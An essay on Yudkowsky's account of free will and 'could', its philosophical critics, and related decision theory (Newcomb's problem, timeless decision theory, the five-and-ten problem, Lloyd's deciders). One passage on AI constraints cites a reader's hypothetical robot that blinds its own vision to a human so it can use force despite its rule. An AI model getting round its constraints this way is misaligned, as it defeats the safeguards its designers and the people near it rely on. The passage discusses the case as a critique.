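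Some philosophers have also attempted the kind of reduction that Yudkowsky says they avoid. David Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real as this one but cut off from it in space and time, so that "there could be talking donkeys" means that one of those worlds contains talking donkeys. Critics objected that Lewis could not specify exactly which worlds exist without using the idea of possibility again. Wolfgang Schwarz calls this kind of argument silly, because a reduction is not a decision procedure. Complete knowledge of the worlds would have to settle every fact about possibility, but Lewis doesn't have to list the worlds. In an essay in his collection *Thoughts*, Stephen Yablo suggests more modestly that talk of possible worlds is a metaphor that still conveys facts. Neither Lewis nor Yablo explains what a brain does when an option seems open, which is what Yudkowsky wants. But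 Lewis did offer a reduction, even if few people can believe in his worlds.

Readers also challenged Yudkowsky's argument that no arrangement of particles corresponds to "there could be four apples on the table". One said it was unfair to ask for such an arrangement, like asking which note corresponds to the C major scale. Another described an ordinary table with three apples on it, and a second table with three apples and a detonator that will set off ten kilograms of explosive if anyone adds more weight. There could be four apples on the first table but not on the second, and the tables are physically different.

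The reader admitted that his answer assumes nobody disconnects the detonator, so someone still has to decide which changes to consider. A third reader argued more generally that a snapshot of the world contains no possibility, necessity or determinism, because all three depend on rules for how the world changes. Yudkowsky's apple test therefore can't show that determinism belongs to the world while possibility exists only in the mind.

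### Does "if I wanted" pass the same test?

Yudkowsky's own analysis of "could" relies on "if I wanted", as Hume's and Ayer's did. Robin Z, a reader who had taken a class on free will, told him that this was almost precisely "classical compatibilism", which Robin had held before the class. G. E. Moore defended a version in *Ethics* (1912), suggesting that "I could have" often means "I should have, if I had chosen".

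In *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964), Roderick Chisholm raised the objection illustrated by Danielle and the puppies. His example was a murderer who would have held back if he had chosen to, but who could not have chosen to. A defender might add that the murderer must also have been *able to choose* differently, but then the analysis contains the word it was supposed to explain. Moore had suggested that "I could have chosen" may mean "I should have chosen, if I had chosen to make the choice", which by Yudkowsky's standards clearly passes the recursive buck.

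In Keith Lehrer's similar example, from *Cans Without Ifs* (1968), round red sweets remind him of drops of blood, and he is so averse to them that he cannot choose to take one.

Yudkowsky's own example of a man on a cliff is NonSuicidalGuy, who he says could jump, although it is impossible that he will hit the ground (assuming he doesn't slip). But the name fits two very different men. One enjoys his life and has no reason to jump, though he would do it to save a child drowning in deep water below. The other has a phobia so severe that he would not jump even then. "He would jump if he chose to" is true of both, but only the second resembles Lehrer with his sweets.

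The planner explanation distinguishes the healthy man from the phobic man better than the conditional one does. The healthy man's brain works out what jumping would lead to, and a different result would change his decision, whereas the phobic man's decision would stay the same. But Yudkowsky describes NonSuicidalGuy as built *never* to choose to jump. Taken literally, that puts him in the phobic man's position, which makes it hard to accept "he could jump" as a description of his freedom.

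Another reader, Joseph Knecht, asked how "if I wanted" differs from "if 1 = 2". He argued that under determinism a person could not have wanted anything else, so a conditional that begins "if I had wanted" is true only because its first half can never be true. Yudkowsky replied that people don't know which decision is determined until they have made it, but that there is otherwise no difference. He conceded too much, because "if I wanted to step off the cliff, I would" is true and "if I wanted to hover in mid-air, I would" is false. If both were like "if 1 = 2", both would be true.

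Elsewhere in the same thread, Yudkowsky provides what is needed for a better answer. A planner evaluates an action by performing what he calls surgery on a causal model. It sets the action to some value, ignores whatever would normally have caused it, and computes the effects. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, it calculates *P*(outcome | do(action)). This gives different answers for stepping and hovering, and it works even if the agent will never perform the action.

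Knecht also charged that Yudkowsky had repeated Brandon's mistake, because "reachable" means "able to be reached". Yudkowsky told him to replace the word with "fizzbin", since the planner's instructions for applying the label work the same way whatever the label is called. Knecht objected that this still divides states into those it is *possible* to label and those it is not. A third reader answered that the procedure is deterministic, so there are only states the program labels and states it doesn't. Knecht is wrong about this, because a machine can follow the instructions without a concept of possibility.

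As a reader called Cyan pointed out, the important difference from Brandon is that Brandon treated realizability as a property of the world, while Yudkowsky treated reachability as a property of the mind. The fizzbin procedure explains without circularity why an option feels open, provided brains do something similar.

But the label can be wrong. One reader observed that people sometimes label a state reachable when it is physically impossible, and that this leads to many accidental injuries and deaths. If someone believes they can clear a gap between two roofs and can't, their planner has still worked as described. Saying what it got wrong requires a fact about what would happen if they jumped. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, raised a related problem in the comments on *Possibility and Could-ness*. Clever algorithms examine very few options, and nobody considers jumping off a cliff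 in a clown suit, yet people think they could do it. He asked whether a slow algorithm that examines more options therefore has more choices. The natural fix is to say that an option is open if the planner *would* label it reachable if it considered it, which is again a claim about what would happen. Yudkowsky's account therefore depends on counterfactuals, both to say when the feeling of ability is accurate and to cover options that nobody has thought about, though it doesn't covertly assume "could".

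Philosophers also disagree about how ability relates to possibility. Anthony Kenny argued that ability requires more than possibility. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once by luck, so a hit is possible, but he lacks the ability to hit it. Yudkowsky's procedure handles this case well because it labels only *reliable* consequences.

Most philosophers think that nobody can do what is absolutely impossible, such as drawing a round square, although Jack Spencer disputes this in *Able to Do the Impossible* (2017). NonSuicidalGuy's jump is impossible only in a narrower sense, given his brain and the laws of physics. Lewis illustrated this kind of restriction by saying that he could speak Finnish and an ape could not, because his larynx and nervous system allowed it, but that nobody should take him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he had never learned the language. Both claims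 are true because they hold different facts fixed. Similarly, NonSuicidalGuy can jump given his legs and the edge of the cliff, but not given the complete state of his brain. An incompatibilist can accept this and still insist that freedom requires an ability to jump with the brain, the past and the laws exactly as they are.

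## What did rationalists take from the posts about agency?

On 17 June 2008, the same day as *Grasping Slippery Things*, Yudkowsky published *Ghosts in the Machine*, which applies his account of choice to AI. He reports that when people hear about Friendly AI, many object that an AI able to rewrite its own code would just remove any constraints on it. This objection relies on the image of a little person inside the computer who reads the programmers' instructions and decides whether to obey. Yudkowsky answers that the program *is* the AI, so any decision to remove a constraint would have to come from the code.

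He borrows some stories from programming tutors. One student had to write a program that calculated a cookie recipe for a given number of people, and began with the line "Preheat oven to 350". Another printed his totals before calculating them, and thought the computer should put the steps in the right order because that order was logical.

The argument gets rid of the little person but doesn't show that constraints will hold. One reader imagined a robot with a rule against using much force when it sees a human. Following only its code, the robot adjusts its vision so that it no longer sees the human, and then pushes. The post also describes programmers who write the AI's decision procedure themselves, whereas today's systems learn most of theirs from data.

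People on LessWrong were still linking to the post in June 2025, but not everyone who links to it agrees. The 2015 post *Are there really no ghosts in the machine?* responded to readers who had used Yudkowsky's argument to deny that a friendly AI could have goals contrary to its programming.

### Choosing what an algorithm outputs

In 2009 Yudkowsky built the same account of choice into a theory of how agents *should* choose, mainly in response to Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a very reliable predictor offers a player a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that one, and nothing otherwise. *Causal decision theory*, which judges an action by what it causes, recommends taking both boxes because the choice can't change their contents. But players who take both usually leave with $1,000,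 while players who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1 million.

In Yudkowsky's alternative, *timeless decision theory*, an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he explains this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both multiplying 123 by 456. Someone who knows how both machines work but hasn't done the multiplication can see 56,088 on the Mars display and know what the Venus display shows. They can infer this without any signal passing between the planets because both displays depend on the same arithmetic.

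A player and a good predictor are in a similar position, because the predictor has worked out what the player's algorithm will output. The agent therefore performs Pearl's surgery on the output of the algorithm, and not on the movement of its own hand. It picks the action *A* with the highest value of

Σ *U*(*O*) × *P*(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *O*, *U* is the score of an outcome, and □→ means "if this were so, that would follow". Supposing that the algorithm outputs "one box" also changes what the predictor expected, so the million is there.

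*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* says that timeless decision theory was the hidden background to *Causality and Moral Responsibility*. Yudkowsky's claim that upbringing settles *who* decides, while the decision is still up to that person, matches two steps in the theory's calculation, in which the agent takes the starting state of its computation as given and then considers different outputs. He writes that the free will posts and the decision theory together end the question "without even a tiny trace of confusion or dissatisfaction". But he admits that he can't yet say in general how to draw the causal diagram when computations depend on or reason about one another.

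Philosophers have disputed whether the recommended choices are rational. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses the theory's successor, functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares. Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. A player who can see the million is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend taking only the box with the million, because agents who do so generally end up richer. Schwarz thinks taking both is still the rational choice, even though people who choose rationally in this game usually find the million missing.

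Anna Salamon, another LessWrong contributor, wrote a series of posts that autumn about the words "could" and "would". People and chess programs compare options, as the bus program does, while a thermostat or a river has effects without considering any alternatives. Salamon asked what an agent is estimating when it works out the result of an action it won't take. If the agent is certain to take one action, asking what would happen if it took another means asking what would follow from an impossible event. She also showed that the answer depends on what the agent imagines changing. The last column of her comparison concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray.

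| What the agent imagines changing | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma with a distant program running the same algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its physical action | Takes both boxes | Betrays |
| Its internal circuitry | Takes one box | Betrays |
| Its algorithm's output | Takes one box | Cooperates |

A reader replied that there is no puzzle, because an agent that hasn't decided yet doesn't know which of its options are impossible. Yudkowsky thought this was slightly wrong, because the agent must not know in advance which action is *best*. An agent that does whatever it expects to do could hear "I know you'll shoot yourself", say "OK thanks!" and shoot itself. Another reader compared this to a calculator that is supposed to display "whatever I display for 2 + 2", so that any number would be correct.

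### The five-and-ten problem

The bus program didn't have to work out what "would" means, because its programmer had supplied the outcome of each action. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) considers an agent that is part of the world it reasons about and has to work out those outcomes itself. The agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and its goal is only to get money. It knows its own code and the code of its small universe, which pays whatever amount the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

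If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five, although one would expect it to take the ten. The cause is the sentence *P*: "If I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0."

1. Suppose that *P* has a proof. The agent will eventually find it, see that 5 is more than 0, and take the five.
2. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
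4. Therefore, if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this by following steps 1 to 3.
5. *Löb's theorem* states that if a system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can prove *P*.
6. So *P* does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

The reasoning is circular but valid. *P* is true only because anything follows from a false statement, yet the agent treats it as information about what the ten is worth. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* concludes that the logical "if" is a poor substitute for the "if" people use when weighing options. That leaves open how an agent should compute the right kind of "if".

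Switching to probabilities doesn't help an agent that is certain what it will do. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, which gives 0/0 for an action the agent is sure it won't take. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the probability is well defined but may still not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It concludes that turning right is a sign of insanity, so it keeps turning left.

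The agent could also try unusual actions now and then to learn what happens. But an action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken as a habit. Suppose an employer can read the code of applicants for a security guard job. A guard who steals once in a random experiment may get away with it because the employer couldn't foresee it, but the employer wouldn't hire a guard who was programmed to steal.

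This problem bears on Yudkowsky's explanation of "could". He may be right that alternatives exist in the planner and not in the world, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that calling counterfactuals subjective "doesn't dissolve the mystery". Agents still compare options somehow, and some ways of comparing them lead to taking the five. People have no trouble taking the ten, but nobody can yet write a general description of what they do right.

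*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes progress on parts of this by treating an action as an intervention from outside, performing Pearl's surgery on the action itself. In the five-and-ten problem, that means deleting the agent's code and giving the universe the value 10. The universe then pays out 10, and the false "if" never comes up. But someone has to separate the agent from the rest of the world before the method can start, and Demski and Garrabrant's agent has no outside view from which to do that. Someone also has to decide what to delete when the world contains copies of the agent.

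*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that are part of the world they predict, so they predict their own actions along with everything else. They treat a possible action as evidence about what similar agents will do. An agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself therefore cooperates, since its copy will do the same. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents settle into a stable pattern in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, provided the true universe was among the possibilities they started with. This is an advance in explaining how agents can model one another. But a possible action has a clear meaning as evidence only if the agent thinks it might take that action, so an agent that is certain it will take the five still needs another way to value the ten.

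A third approach concerns what an agent should believe while it is searching for proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes *logical induction*, which assigns a probability to each unproved statement, much as a market prices a share, and adjusts the probabilities as proofs come in. An agent could use this to estimate how likely another program is to cooperate before it can prove anything about that program. Demski and Garrabrant's warning still applies, since reasonable uncertainty about an action doesn't guarantee reasonable expectations about its results.

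### Can a decider know its decision in advance?

Yudkowsky's explanation of the feeling of freedom depends on people not knowing what they will decide. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, argues that some of this ignorance is unavoidable. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), he considers "deciders", programs that answer yes-or-no questions within a time limit and count as answering no if they run out of time.

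Suppose all deciders and questions are numbered, and someone has a method *f* for predicting any decider's answer to any question within the same time limit, so that *f*(*d*, *k*) is decider *d*'s answer to question *k*. They could then build a decider, *g*, that computes *f*(*k*, *k*) when given question *k* and answers the opposite. Since *g* is a decider, it has a number. When *g* gets the question with that number, the predicted answer is *f*(*g*, *g*), but *g* gives the opposite. So no such method exists, and any general method for predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than they do.

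Lloyd draws a stronger conclusion, that a decider can't know her decision without in effect simulating the whole process, which takes at least as much effort as making the decision. But the proof shows only that no method is fast enough in *all* cases, and many individual decisions are easy to predict. Lloyd writes that for years he would study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

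Lloyd's "Turing test" has four questions, which the decider answers about itself: whether it makes decisions, whether it does so by reasoning that a computer could simulate, whether it can at least partly simulate itself and others, and whether it can predict its own decisions. Anything that honestly answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it can't model itself. Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system comes close to passing. But none of the questions covers whether the decider represents several actions as open to it, which is the other half of Yudkowsky's explanation. Someone can be uncertain about what they will do without feeling able to do several things, as when they are waiting for a sneeze.

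*Free agency and determinism* (2021) builds on Lloyd's argument but looks for a sense in which an agent is the actual source of what it does. On this account, a process is the source of its behaviour if anyone who successfully predicts that behaviour must, in effect, reproduce the process. This is a much weaker condition than being an ultimate source, since the process can itself have earlier causes. The paper identifies obstacles to defining this condition precisely and doesn't fully overcome them.

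### Later answers to the homework problem

The method of dissolving questions also spread to other subjects. In "Diseased thinking" (2010), Scott Alexander applied it to arguments about whether obesity is a disease. Using Yudkowsky's network with a central unit, he argued that once people know how far obesity has biological causes, how much willpower affects it and which treatments help, there is no further fact about whether it is *really* a disease. People want to know whether to offer sympathy, blame or treatment, and Alexander proposed deciding that by the results. He thought blame makes sense only where it does more good than harm.

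LessWrong users kept attempting the original exercise. Posts linking to *Dissolving the Question* include "Solution to the free will homework problem" from November 2019 and "A cognitive algorithm for 'free will'" from July 2021.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, gave a much fuller answer in his 2024 series *Intuitive Self-Models*. He starts from the idea that the brain constantly builds models to predict what it senses, and also models its own activity. In most people, he proposes, this self-model contains a "homunculus", a little agent that seems to cause thoughts and actions. The brain can't fully predict what this agent will do, and people experience that unpredictability as a property of the agent itself, as though nothing earlier could cause its choices. This explains why a decision seems to begin with a self, which reachability alone does not explain. It is still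 a hypothesis about the brain, though Byrnes connects it to much more psychology than Yudkowsky did.

More recent discussions have often returned to definitions. One LessWrong writer argued against Sam Harris's denial of free will but accepted that the two of them hardly disagree about the physical world. He preferred a vocabulary that distinguishes being convinced by an argument from falling off a cliff. When a reader suggested replacing "free will" with "self-determination", he thought the change might resolve half of the dispute.

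### Was the solution new?

In a comment on a 2012 LessWrong post about the Sequences and academic research, a critic complained that the site treated free will as solved because of a few blog posts that only explained compatibilism. He found no discussion there of the usual objections to compatibilism and no engagement with the philosophers who reject it. The complaint is largely fair. Hume's and Moore's analyses of "could" are close to Yudkowsky's, and the standard counterexamples to those analyses were decades old by 2008. Yudkowsky's planner also had a precedent in Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006), which describes deterministic "choice machines" that evaluate actions they will not take.

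A defender answered that he had never credited Yudkowsky with inventing compatibilism and had worked out the basic idea himself in junior high school. Another reply was that Yudkowsky was explaining why people's minds give them the impression of free will. Most compatibilist arguments don't try to do that.

One critic, who called himself a naturalistic libertarian, was not impressed by this reply. *Libertarians* in this debate are incompatibilists who think that people have free will. He pointed out that things would seem the same to people whether Yudkowsky's theory or his own was true. He was right, so the feeling can't be used to choose between the two theories. But libertarians also lose some evidence, because if a deterministic planner would produce the feeling anyway, having it is no reason to believe in undetermined choices.

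He also attacked the claim that free will requires determinism, arguing that computers can use random numbers and still run reliable programs. For example, when two devices on an Ethernet network transmit at the same moment, their messages collide. If both waited the same fixed time before trying again, they would collide forever, so each waits for a random time. His opponent replied that random numbers are useful only because a program uses them in a lawful way. The example shows that some randomness is compatible with control, which Yudkowsky's talk of "patches" of lawfulness already allows. It doesn't show that control needs true randomness, since the devices could also avoid collisions by waiting for different times based on their serial numbers.

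The two sides also argued about how much philosophers' opinions should count. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which they were discussing, about 59% of the philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards compatibilism. The share was the same in the 2020 survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2023, while 19% accepted or leaned towards libertarianism and 11% towards the view that there is no free will. The defender gave the experts little weight because more of them take both boxes in Newcomb's problem than take one, which was still true in 2020, by 39% to 31%. His critic replied that a question on which some 40% of the experts disagree has hardly been settled, and that even the philosophers who accept compatibilism don't think it is obvious.
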